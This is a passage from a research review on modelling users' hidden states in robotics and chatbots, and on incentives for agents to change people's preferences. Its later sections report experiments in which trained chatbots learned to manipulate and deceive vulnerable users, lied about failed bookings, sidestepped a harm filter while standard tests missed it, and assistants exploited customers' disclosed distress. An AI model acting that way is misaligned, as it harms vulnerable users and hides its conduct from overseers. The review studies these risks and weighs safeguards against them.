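Sagheb and colleagues show that simplifying their framework produces several existing methods. If the person knows the robot's planned actions and there are no long-term rules to learn, nothing is hidden, and the problem becomes an MDP that matches the Stackelberg method. The framework becomes a hidden-strategy method such as LILI if φ stays constant, the robot keeps only its best estimate of the hidden state, and the robot expects to see the true state at the next step. The last assumption is the QMDP approximation described earlier. These derivations show what each simpler method leaves out, but experiments are needed to determine whether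 the omissions matter.

### Does the larger model help?

Sagheb and colleagues first compared the full model with the Stackelberg method on simulated drivers. A driver became assertive if the robot car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, and defensive again after a crash. The robot car slowed drivers more and caused fewer collisions when it used the full model.

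In this simulation, the driver's long-term state depends only on past merges and crashes, which the robot has seen. A designer who knew the rule could calculate that state from the log and use an MDP, as with the dose variable in HeartSteps. A car that merged at every second encounter would never exceed three merges in six, so it could keep a defensive driver defensive without inferring anything. However, it would give up the chance to slow the driver in the other encounters. The study didn't test this schedule.

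In another set of simulations, Sagheb and colleagues compared the full model with the hidden-strategy method of Parekh and Losey in three tasks, with 50 simulated people and 100 interactions each. The full model influenced the simulated people significantly more often in all three. With both methods, the robot could observe the person's position, which often revealed their current strategy, so the main difficulty was learning how that strategy would change. These simulations don't show which method would work better with real people.

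Twenty drivers met each of three robot cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the Stackelberg method, another added random noise to that method's actions, and the third used the full model. The full-model car slowed drivers significantly more than either alternative in both settings, and it still crossed the intersection ahead of drivers at the end of the 30 encounters. It also had fewer collisions than both alternatives at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

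Participants found the full model's car less predictable than the others and said they had to change their own driving more. Part of its advantage may therefore come from being hard to predict. The noisy car is only a partial test of this, because people can still easily recognize a car's overall plan when its steering and speed are noisy. A car that chose at random between merging and holding back would be a better test.

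A drone study makes this explanation more plausible. The drone crossed the path of 11 people who were carrying blocks across a room, 25 times with each of two methods. The Stackelberg method always made the drone back away when the person came within a certain distance. The other method simplifies the full model by assuming that the robot will see the hidden state two steps from now. It also adds a term to the robot's reward for how uncertain the person is about the robot's aims.

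The drone with the simplified model spent significantly less time backing away. In practice, the extra term made it switch randomly between yielding at short and long distances. A memoryless policy could do the same, so the result does not show that the drone needed a belief about the person. The study also provides only weak evidence that influence fades. The Stackelberg drone backed away for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant.

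Mun and colleagues' later merging car also has two levels of hidden state. Sagheb and colleagues leave open how to extend their framework to several people at once. If each driver had two possible strategies and two possible sets of rules, a belief about one driver would cover four combinations, but a joint belief about five drivers would cover 4⁵ = 1,024.

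## Does the conversation history make a chatbot user's state observable?

A robot infers a person's intentions mostly from their movements, whereas a chatbot's user often states them outright. The language model behind the chatbot can also read the whole conversation before each reply. A simple way to handle the user's hidden state is therefore to treat the transcript as the state and the problem as an MDP. This is sound if the transcript is complete and the language model can use all of it, but it doesn't make the user's trust, confusion or motivation observable.

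### Why the transcript is a valid state

Let h be the history of the conversation, a the chatbot's next reply and o the user's next message. The history after that message is

h′ = (h, a, o)

The chatbot has access to the history h and its action a, so only the next observation o is uncertain. The probability of o, P(o | h, a), and the expected reward depend by definition only on h and a. A complete history therefore always has the Markov property, however complicated the user is. An explicit belief can't add any information about the user, because the chatbot would have to compute it from the same history.

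The user's state is still hidden. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions having taken a new medicine for two weeks. The user may be anxious about side effects, confidently tracking progress or thinking of stopping. Three such users, one in each situation, share a single state in the MDP if their conversations have been identical so far. The expected rewards in that state average over the three users, as they would with a belief, and the best reply may be a question. Calling the problem an MDP does not change what the chatbot knows or should do, but a designer who takes the label to mean that the user is fully known may never train the chatbot to ask.

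Learning is harder than the argument suggests, because almost every conversation longer than a few messages is unique. The reminder app had so few states that it could learn the value of each from repeated visits, but a chatbot has to generalize from similar conversations. An explicit belief might help by reducing a long transcript to the few quantities that matter.

### Dialogue systems of the 2000s

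Before language models, researchers used POMDPs for telephone dialogue systems mainly because these systems misheard their users. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, explains that speech recognition errors are widespread and hard to detect reliably, so the state of the conversation is never certain. Suppose a caller is equally likely to want a hotel or a hostel, and the system recognizes the word correctly 70% of the time. If it hears "hotel", the probability of a hotel is 0.70. If it asks again and hears "hotel" again, the probability rises to 0.84, provided that the errors are independent. If it hears "hostel" the second time, the probability returns to 0.50, whereas a system that kept only the latest word would rate the hostel as more likely.

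The method worked on toy systems, but Williams reports that direct applications ran into problems. In their 2013 review, *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues write that exact computation is intractable for realistic dialogues. One solution, from Young, Schatzmann and colleagues in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, is to group similar states and choose actions in a smaller summary space. For instance, a tourist information system can keep one probability for all price ranges until a caller mentions price.

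Typed chat removes uncertainty about the user's words, and a language model does not need a list of possible states. But the user's condition remains hidden.

### What recent models treat as hidden

In the simplest recent models, the hidden part of the user's state is fixed. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as a pair (h, g), where h is the visible conversation and g is a goal that the user has from the start. The state has mixed observability because the agent sees h but not g. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) studies a health coach whose users each belong to one of four types, defined by high or low health literacy and high or low confidence in their own abilities.

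In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, introduced earlier, the user's request changes on a fixed schedule, whatever the chatbot replies.

In other models, the assistant's actions change the hidden state. Luo and colleagues model a counselling client whose readiness to change a habit depends on what the counsellor says. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) models a user who may be engaged, confused, frustrated or bored, and the way the chatbot explains things changes which of these states the user is in. Zhu and colleagues simulate a user who forgets what they have seen, but the assistant can remind the user.

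| Study | Hidden part | What changes it in the model | Did the study compare explicit inference with plain history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Goal | Nothing | No |
| Ozolcer and Bae | Type of user | Nothing | No |
| *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* | Current request | A fixed schedule | Only by supplying the true request |
| Zhu and colleagues | Memory capacity and contents | Contents change through forgetting and reminders | No |
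| Luo and colleagues | Readiness to change | The counsellor's replies | Yes, for predicting readiness |
| Schuchert and Holz | Engagement, confusion, frustration and boredom | The style of explanation | No |

### Can models use a complete transcript?

The evolving-intent benchmark tests whether a model can use a conversation history that contains everything it needs to answer the final turn. It turns single questions from existing tests into conversations of up to seven turns. The simulated user reveals details gradually, corrects earlier details and switches to related tasks, with two changes of each kind. The last turn always arrives at the original question, so the original test can grade the answer.

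The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the nine models tested.

| Task | GPT 5.5, single question | GPT 5.5, changing request | Gemini 3.1 Pro, single question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0 | 80.5 | 98.0 | 82.0 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Search | 65.0 | 57.0 | 51.0 | 40.0 |
| Software engineering | 86.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |

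The software figures come from only 50 problems, so each problem accounts for two percentage points. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero on these problems, but largely because it ran out of tool calls, which is a different failure from misunderstanding the user.

Switching tasks lowered scores the most. In mathematics, GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% when the user only revealed details, 97.0% when they only revised them and 87.5% when they only switched tasks. After a switch, the model has to discard part of the earlier conversation and keep the rest, which is harder than adding new details.

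The study also gave the model the hidden state directly. On database queries with task switches, GPT 5.5 scored 65% from the history alone and 75% when each turn included a correct statement of everything the user had asked for so far. It scored 80% on the single questions. The statement thus recovered two-thirds of the loss, and the rest came from the model acting badly on a correctly stated request amid older, conflicting text.

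This is an upper limit on what explicit inference could add here, because a real system has to infer the request. When GPT 5.1 had to state the user's current request after every turn of the mathematics conversations, it was right 98% of the time with two reveals, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two task switches. A written estimate of the request would therefore be least reliable after task switches, where it is most useful. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, since it is possible to infer the request correctly from the transcript.

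### Shortened transcripts

Long conversations exceed what a model can read or use well, so many systems summarize them. The summary is then the agent state, and a summary written before the user's needs change may omit a detail that matters later.

Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *U-Fold*, tested this on agents that handle shop orders, deliveries and travel bookings for simulated users. They compared an agent that read the full history with two earlier methods, ReSum and IterResearch, which replace older text with summaries. Their method, U-Fold, stores the full history. After every user message, it writes a new summary and to-do list and selects the tool results that are relevant now. The table gives average scores out of 100 for two of the five language models.

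| Model and task | Full history | ReSum | IterResearch | U-Fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, retail | 70.0 | 55.7 | 24.3 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, delivery | 48.5 | 31.5 | 29.5 | 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 85.2 | 69.6 | 76.5 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, delivery | 55.8 | 53.8 | 50.8 | 59.0 |

Discarding the history was usually much worse than keeping it. Agents with the older summaries also made more tool calls, because they had to look up facts again. An agent can easily query a database again, but if it has lost a user's earlier remark, it has to ask the user to repeat it.

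U-Fold had no information that the full-history agent lacked, yet it scored between 1.1 and 3.4 points higher on average, depending on the model. Its advantage grew when the experimenters added irrelevant data to the tool results. On in-store tasks with a smaller model, the full-history agent then fell from 43.5 to 11.0 and U-Fold from 44.0 to 27.0. Organizing the history explicitly can help even though it adds no information. But U-Fold also makes extra calls to the language model at every turn, and its summary describes what the user wants without giving probabilities, so the comparison doesn't test a belief about the user's condition.

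### What never enters the transcript

Even an unshortened transcript may leave out the time. The reminder app's users recover while the app waits, but a transcript without time stamps looks the same two steps after an unanswered message as it does immediately after. The chatbot's software can easily fix this by adding the current time to the text.

A chatbot has even less information about the user if each conversation starts with an empty transcript. It then treats someone it has discouraged for a month like a new user. Stored notes about past sessions can help, but they carry the same risks as the summaries described above. Su and colleagues point out that current benchmarks don't capture the complexity of real use across several sessions.

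A chatbot also can't observe effects that the user never mentions. Suppose a user follows its advice about a quarrel at work and the quarrel gets worse. The transcript is still a valid state for predicting the user's next message. But if the designer cares about the user's life at work and nobody measures it, no kind of memory will let the chatbot learn that the advice was bad.

The transcript can also overstate what the user knows. Participants in Schuchert and Holz's user study said they read 72% to 78% of the chatbots' text on average. A chatbot's text is therefore an exact record of its actions but a poor record of what the user has taken in.

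Their system, Aura, adds information that a transcript lacks by recording the user's facial expressions with a webcam while the chatbot is answering. It turns these into a belief about whether the user is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. It then uses QMDP to choose a style, such as simpler language or a concrete example, and can change the style from one sentence to the next. Each of the 20 participants used Aura, the Llama 3 model it is based on, and GPT-4o to learn about easily confused concepts.

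Participants spent 73 seconds per task conversing with Aura, compared with 100 for Llama 3 and 93 for GPT-4o. Eleven of the 20 preferred Aura. Participants rated their own learning higher with Aura than with Llama 3, but a test across all three systems found no significant difference. Quiz scores were about the same, at 89% to 90%.

The study can't show how much the belief contributed. Aura's special styles include summaries and simpler sentences, which might save any reader time. Comparing Aura with a version that switched styles at random would have tested this, and comparing it with one that used only the latest facial expression would have tested whether the belief helped. Facial expressions are also weak evidence of confusion, and they differ between people and cultures, as Schuchert and Holz acknowledge.

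### Does explicit inference help a counsellor?

Luo and colleagues come closest to comparing a belief with plain history. Their system, PUMA, conducts motivational interviewing, a form of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The client is in one of three stages: not considering a change, considering it or preparing for it. PUMA keeps a belief about the stage and a set of rules about how the client responds. It scores each possible counselling action a by

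G(a) = E[H(s′ | o′, a)] + E[−log p(o′)]

and chooses the action with the lowest score. The first term is the uncertainty H about the client's next stage s′ that would remain after the client's reply o′. The second is small when the likely replies are ones the designer prefers, where p expresses that preference. An action can therefore be worth taking just for what it reveals. A language model carries out most of these steps by following written instructions, so PUMA differs from a chatbot that reads the history mainly in writing down intermediate conclusions.

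On 427 turns from recorded counselling sessions, PUMA identified the client's current stage 68.9% of the time. A model of the same family that read the history in a long prompt did so 66.7% of the time, a difference of about nine turns. In a second test, on 133 real counselling transcripts, the models classified the client as speaking for change, against it or neither. PUMA was right 63.9% of the time about the current turn and 53.2% about the next one. The better of two long-prompt versions scored 60.2% and 43.0%, and one of the two used a model four times as large as PUMA's. Explicit inference thus helped a little in recognizing the client's current state and more in predicting the next one.

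These tests measure prediction. To measure outcomes, Luo and colleagues had PUMA and several other systems counsel simulated clients. The table shows how many clients reached the preparation stage when all systems used the same small language model.

| System | Clients who reached preparation |
|---|---|
| PUMA | 75.9% |
| PUMA without the belief | 62.1% |
| PUMA without its rules about the client in planning | 62.1% |
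| PUMA without its scoring of actions | 62.1% |
| PUMA with neither rules nor planning | 55.2% |
| Best other counselling system | 52.0% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 29 clients, so removing the belief changed the outcome for about four of them. Without the belief, PUMA's lead over the best other system fell from 24 percentage points to 10. But state inference does not guarantee success. The full version of CAMI, an earlier counselling system that also infers the client's state, brought only 28% of clients to the preparation stage, the same as its basic version. The long-prompt model was not tested in these conversations, so the comparison with it, which matters most for an agent, is missing.

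A language model also rated the quality of the counselling, giving PUMA 4.4 out of 5 and the human counsellors in the original recordings 3.9. These scores are at least as much evidence of how that model rates counselling as of how good the counsellors were.

### A health coach and a forgetful user

Ozolcer and Bae studied only seven real users, all students, and collected 280 ratings of the coach's replies over several days. They used these logs to estimate how well other policies would have done, giving more weight to turns in which the coach acted as the other policy would have. Always using a tool, such as web search or data analysis, had the highest estimated value, at 0.304. A policy that took the user's health literacy into account had an estimated value of 0.113, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

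The average hid large estimated differences between users. Compared with no tools, constant tool use raised satisfaction by 0.53 standard deviations for users with high literacy and low confidence, but lowered it by 1.44 standard deviations for those with low literacy and high confidence. But with seven people in four groups, some of these estimates may be based on one or two people. The coach also knew users' health literacy from a questionnaire, so the result applies to a measured trait, not an inferred one.

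The method treats every turn as a separate decision, so it can't detect how one turn affects later ones. Average ratings fell from 4.36 in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth. The coach may have tired its users, or the later questions may have been harder. The evaluation can't distinguish these explanations because it takes the state of the conversation at each turn as given.

Ozolcer and Bae also ran a simulation in which the coach earned a small bonus in the first two turns for reducing its uncertainty about the user's type. Success rose from 93.5% to 97.0% with the larger bonus. However, the coach identified the type correctly only 4.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% without a bonus and 25% for random guessing among the four types. The bonus may have encouraged useful early actions, but the improvement can't have come from knowing the users better.

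The experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows what inference can do when the model of the person is correct. It involves no language model. A simulated user looks at an object in a maze and has to walk to the matching exit, but at each step may forget what they saw. The assistant sees the maze and the user's movements. It can do nothing, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one.

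A particle filter estimated the user's rate of forgetting from their movements. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps, although users with different rates sometimes behaved alike at first. The assistant learned to leave users with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful ones and give direct advice to those who would forget a reminder at once. But the filter used an exact model of forgetting and only had to estimate the rate. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test an assistant that learned directly from the movements, without a belief about the rate. A neural network with memory might have learned the same behaviour.

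### Credit for an early reply

A chatbot also has to learn which of its replies mattered. Suppose it asks a good question in its first reply and the conversation succeeds six turns later. The usual training methods give every reply the same credit for the final result. Methods that estimate the value of an unfinished conversation can in principle assign credit more accurately, but Wang and colleagues found such estimates hard to learn because users with the same goal write very different messages.

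They instead trained a second language model to score each reply, so that the scores together predict the final result. If Rₖ is the score of reply k and R the final reward, reply k receives

R × exp(Rₖ/η) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ/η)

where η sets how evenly the method divides the reward. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, η = 1 and a final reward of 0.8, the three replies receive 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07.

Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated users who revealed a mathematics problem piece by piece, wanted a particular document, or described the symptoms of an illness. The table gives the results for one training method, with each task scored on its own scale from 0 to 100.

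| How training divided the reward | Mathematics | Documents | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward to every reply | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares chosen by a language model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Learned shares | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Human experts picked the best and worst replies in 32 conversations, and the learned scores agreed with 48 of their 64 choices. Random choices would agree with 16. The chatbot in every row acted on the history alone, so these gains come from better credit assignment, without the chatbot explicitly inferring the goal.

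The method gives every reply in a successful conversation a positive share of the reward, even a reply that annoyed the user. It also assigns the reward when the conversation ends, so a reply gets no credit or blame for a change that appears a week later. Feedback from inside a conversation can even reward a chatbot for manipulating vulnerable users.

### What simulated users can show

Simulated users let researchers repeat a conversation with different chatbots and compare the inferred state with the true one. But the designer decides what the hidden state is, how it changes and how it shows in the user's messages. A good result therefore means the chatbot can handle the kind of person the designer imagined.

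The simulated counselling client of Luo and colleagues shows how specific these assumptions are. The simulator takes sentences about the client's beliefs, motivations and acceptable plans from a written profile. It counts a sentence as addressed when a language-processing program rates something the counsellor says as similar enough to it. The client starts to consider a change once the counsellor has addressed 30% of the sentences. A readiness score must then reach a threshold, which is 0.5 unless the recorded sessions provided a better value. Addressing an acceptable plan for the first time adds 0.5, so one such remark can be enough. A real client might regard the same remark as pressure and become less willing to change.

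These assumptions also favour PUMA's belief, because PUMA tracks the same three hidden stages that the simulator uses to generate the client's behaviour. With real clients, the designer would first have to find out whether three stages describe them well.

Using real people in the final test solves only part of this problem. Schuchert and Holz tested Aura on people, but its rules for how users react to each style came from 24,929 conversations generated by GPT-4o. Aura uses those rules to update its belief about the user, so a mistake in them can distort that belief even if Aura reads every expression from the webcam correctly.

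Simulated users that sound realistic may still not react as real people would. A language model rated the realism of Luo and colleagues' simulated clients at 3.8 out of 5, higher than for four other simulators. But two of those four matched the mix of client actions in the real sessions slightly better. Even a perfect match wouldn't show how people would react to a new counsellor. Two simulators can reproduce the same recorded behaviour and still lead to opposite policies, as with the fatigue and engagement models of the reminder app.

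The conversations simulated by Luo and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues also leave out everything that happens afterwards, so a chatbot would score just as well if it made its users more dependent on it or less willing to come back.

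## How does the choice of model affect an agent's incentive to change the person?

Whether an agent gains by changing a person depends largely on its reward, which the designer chooses in addition to the model. The choice between an MDP and a POMDP determines what the agent knows about the person when it acts. An agent may gain by changing someone's preferences even if it observes them perfectly, and it may learn to change them by trial and error even if it can't observe them at all. What the agent can observe still affects how selectively it can influence people and whether the designer can penalize that influence.

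### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to people whose preferences change. Its dynamic-reward MDP is a tuple (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ). Each θ in Θ is a possible "cognitive state" of the person, which includes anything that affects how they judge the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change this state through the transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so a person can judge the same action differently at different times.

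In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob values being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he values being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Suppose the reward at each step reflects Bob's preferences at that step. The first influencing action then gives a reward of −100, and each later one gives 100. Over two steps, influencing Bob yields a total of 0 and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so influencing him yields more whenever the interaction lasts longer than two steps. If the interaction has no fixed end and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step, influencing him yields more when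 γ is above 0.55.

The table shows the totals for ten steps, depending on which preferences judge them.

| Preferences that judge the ten steps | Always influence | Never influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step | 800 | 100 |
| The natural Bob's | −1,000 | 100 |
| The conspiracy theorist's | 1,000 | −1,000 |

The agent in this example knows Bob's state and how its actions change it. Better inference therefore couldn't resolve the disagreement between the rows.

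### Why adding preferences to the state is not enough

A designer could add θ to the observed state and write a single reward function R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′). The problem is then an ordinary MDP, but the designer still has to decide what the reward is when Bob changes during a step. The most natural choice is to use the preferences he has when the agent acts, which is the rule in the first row of the table.

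Carroll and colleagues prove that an MDP can represent any other choice as well. Let ξ be everything that happens in an interaction, including the person's cognitive states, and let U(ξ) be any score the designer gives it. They construct an MDP whose state at step t is the history

(s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, sₜ, θₜ)

The reward is zero until the last step, when it is U(ξ). A policy is optimal in this MDP exactly when it maximizes the expected value of U. A smaller state is enough for some objectives. If the objective scores each step as the person judges it at the time, the designer only needs to add the current θ to the state.

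The history in this theorem contains Bob's preferences, whereas a chatbot's transcript contains only what he writes. If his preferences are hidden, the agent can maximize the expected value of U given what it has observed, but the designer still has to choose U.

The rewards and transitions don't determine this choice either. In another example, Diana is lying on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energized, she wants the nudges, even at times when she would be too tired to welcome them. Her example has the same rewards and transitions as Bob's, but many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to influencing Bob.

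Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies each to Bob over ten steps, starting from his natural state.

| Objective | How it judges the agent's actions | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By his preferences at each step | Influence | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | By his preferences at the end | Influence | Ignores his earlier objections |
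| Initial | By his preferences at the start | Leave alone | Can lock in the preferences he starts with |
| Natural shifts | By the preferences he would have had without the agent | Leave alone | Gives up on improving the natural course |
| Constrained real-time | By his preferences at each step, but without altering their natural course | Leave alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | By his present preferences, one step at a time | Leave alone | Ignores delayed harm |
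| Privileged | By one set of preferences that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | The designer has to know which set is right |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every possible Bob must do at least as well as without the agent | Leave alone | Often allows only inaction |

Recommender systems that learn to maximize clicks over time resemble the first row, because users click according to their preferences at the time. Standard training of language models on human comparisons resembles the second row, because people judge a reply after reading it.

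An assistant that maximizes someone's initial preferences may still influence them. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. The assistant encourages him to become one. He then dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it.

These are toy examples, and several of the objectives assume that the agent can choose to do nothing. That is plausible for a trainer that can stay silent, but a recommender has to show the user something.

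### Influence by an agent that cannot see it

Removing Bob's preferences from the state doesn't remove the influence. Suppose a bandit sees only its actions and rewards. While it collects data, it chooses each action half the time, so Bob is a conspiracy theorist at half the steps. The average rewards are

Show conspiracy theories: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 100 = 0
Do nothing: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45

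The bandit therefore learns to show Bob conspiracy theories every time. An equally short-sighted agent that could see his state would leave the natural Bob alone, because influencing him would reduce its immediate reward by 100. As with Q-learning in the reminder app, the result depends on how the bandit collected its data. If it had shown conspiracy theories at fewer than about 35% of steps, it would have learned to leave Bob alone.

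An agent that learns from long-run rewards can find the same policy without representing Bob, because always influencing him earns 800 over ten steps and never influencing him earns 100. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes an experiment of this kind by Evans and Kasirzadeh. They simulated users who became more polarized after seeing opposing views, and a simple Q-learning recommender learned to tamper with their preferences. The recommender didn't need a model of political opinion, because polarization changed users' later behaviour, which in turn affected its reward.

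### Inferring preferences from choices

To find out whether a recommender changes people's preferences, a designer has to estimate them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, treat preferences as hidden and infer them from the lists of items that users saw and the items they chose. If u stands for the user's preferences, then

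P(choice | list, history) = Σᵤ P(choice | list, u) P(u | history)

The designer assumes the first factor on the right, which describes how people choose when they have given preferences. The second factor is a belief about the user's next preferences, which a neural network learns by maximizing the probability of the observed choices. The designer can then simulate a new recommender before releasing it by repeatedly predicting a user's preferences, sampling a choice and adding it to the history.

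In tests on simulated users, the network predicted preferences almost as well as exact inference that used the true rules for how preferences change. But the network learned only from the lists and choices, and different beliefs about preferences can imply the same choices, so the designer's assumptions determine which belief it learns. The fatigue and engagement models of the reminder app had the same problem.

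In the simulation, recommenders had an incentive to change users because users with certain preferences chose less randomly, which made them easier to keep engaged. A recommender that planned ahead moved users strongly towards one such set of preferences, and a recommender that considered only the next step did the same to a lesser degree.

### How better information allows more selective manipulation

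Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable and approve of a flattering but harmful reply, which all other users reject. An honest reply gets approval from all the other users and from 20% of the vulnerable ones. If the chatbot can't tell users apart, the honest reply gets 98.4% approval and the flattering one gets 2%, so a chatbot that maximizes approval gives everyone the honest reply.

Now suppose that 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of the others mention feeling dependent on the chatbot. The probability that a user who mentions this is vulnerable is

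0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.65

With these users, flattery gets 65% approval and honesty 48%, so the chatbot now flatters them. If 5% of the other users also mentioned dependence, the probability would be only 0.27 and honesty would again get more approval. More accurate information therefore makes the manipulation worthwhile, although it would help a chatbot with a better reward support these users. Average approval rises only from 98.4% to 98.9%, which a designer watching that average would see as a slight improvement.

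In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found this kind of targeting in an experiment. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. Over several rounds, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The conversations covered personal problems, failed bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

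When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds. For example, it encouraged violence and drug use, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then made only some users vulnerable in the conversations about personal problems. Each user had a short background description, which suggested that vulnerable users were gullible or dependent and that the rest were independent. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them, while it behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. The effect persisted when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

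The chatbot had no explicit belief about vulnerability, but it learned to use cues in the text, so leaving a hidden state out of the model offered no protection.

Common safeguards worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Another language model filtered out conversations it judged harmful. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

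These results show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in practice. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected problems, and their instructions determined what the simulated users rewarded. In the conversations about personal problems, the chatbot replied only once, so the 2% result shows it exploiting a fixed trait rather than gradually changing the person. The conversations about risky actions come closer to influence over time, because the chatbot learned to make users more likely to act, and users who acted gave higher ratings afterwards.

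Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful with this training. Williams and colleagues cite evidence from people in a study by Wen and colleagues, where training on human feedback taught language models to mislead their evaluators. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information through a model's replies to other users.

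### A later test with disclosed vulnerabilities

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether customer-service assistants exploit what customers tell them. The study covered 15 language models and 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. The researchers first recorded which option a model recommended on its own, then instructed it to promote the other. Some customers said, for example, that money was extremely tight, while a matched group said it was not an issue. The researchers measured how much the instruction increased exploitative replies in each group and took the difference.

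Fourteen models promoted the assigned option, and 12 of them did so by using distress or money problems that customers had disclosed. Among the nine open-source models, the instruction raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their matched group, and by 6.7 points more for distressed customers. One assistant told an airline customer with little money to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Without the instruction, it had recommended the refund all 20 times.

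But some models behaved differently with the same information, so an assistant that can see a vulnerability won't necessarily exploit it. GPT-5.4-mini promoted the assigned option in 31.3% of replies under the basic instruction, but the instruction raised exploitation less for customers short of money than for the others. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the assigned option.

This experiment gave the models their goal in an instruction, with no further training, so it doesn't replicate the training experiment. It also used invented customers and single replies, and didn't measure what anyone would have chosen. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues with human participants, in which advice from a model with a hidden objective multiplied the odds of choosing the worse option by five to eight. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so their ratings would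 not have revealed the problem.

### Shorter horizons

Influencing Bob benefits the agent only after two steps, so the designer could limit how far ahead the agent plans. Carroll and colleagues explain that a shorter horizon can put some kinds of influence out of reach and make others no longer worthwhile. They also prove a partial converse for problems in which the agent can change the person once and permanently. In these problems, an agent that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change if its horizon is long enough and the best average reward is higher after the change than without it.

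A short horizon can also hide the downsides of influence. In the Choc–Kale model, ignoring slow change led to constant Choc. Clickbait is a similar case, because it gets more clicks now but makes users lose trust in later recommendations.

Williams and colleagues also found that harmful behaviour can emerge with horizons of one or two replies. They saw no significant increase in harm with horizons of up to ten steps, but attributed this to unstable training, so the effect of longer horizons on language models remains uncertain.

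### Penalties for changing preferences

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed adding two terms to the reward. One measures how well the chosen items match the user's initial preferences. The other measures how well they match what the paper calls natural preferences, which the user would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random. A recommender then loses reward if it keeps users engaged only by changing what they like.

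The table shows total engagement as judged by each set of preferences, when training and evaluation both used the true rules of the simulation.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

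The unpenalized long-term recommender had the highest engagement by the usual measure, but its users' original selves would have got nothing from the items they ended up choosing. The penalty largely corrected this, as expected, because training gave equal weight to all three columns. The penalty also lowered ordinary engagement by 30%, below that of the unpenalized short-term recommender, so a company paid for engagement would have a reason not to use it.

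A real recommender would have to calculate the penalty from estimated preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with their learned model of users. For an unpenalized long-term recommender, the three measures added up to 3.36, but the learned model estimated 7.17. For a penalized one, the true total was 15.52 and the estimate was 15.15. The estimates ranked the two recommenders correctly, but the estimate for the unpenalized one was more than twice its true total.

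The penalty also depends on the baseline. Using the person's initial preferences as the baseline discourages the agent from helping them develop new interests. Using the preferences they would develop under random recommendations allows some change, but those preferences still depend on what is in the catalogue, and nobody has shown that they are better. People use a tutor or Diana's trainer in order to change, so either baseline could penalize the agent for succeeding.

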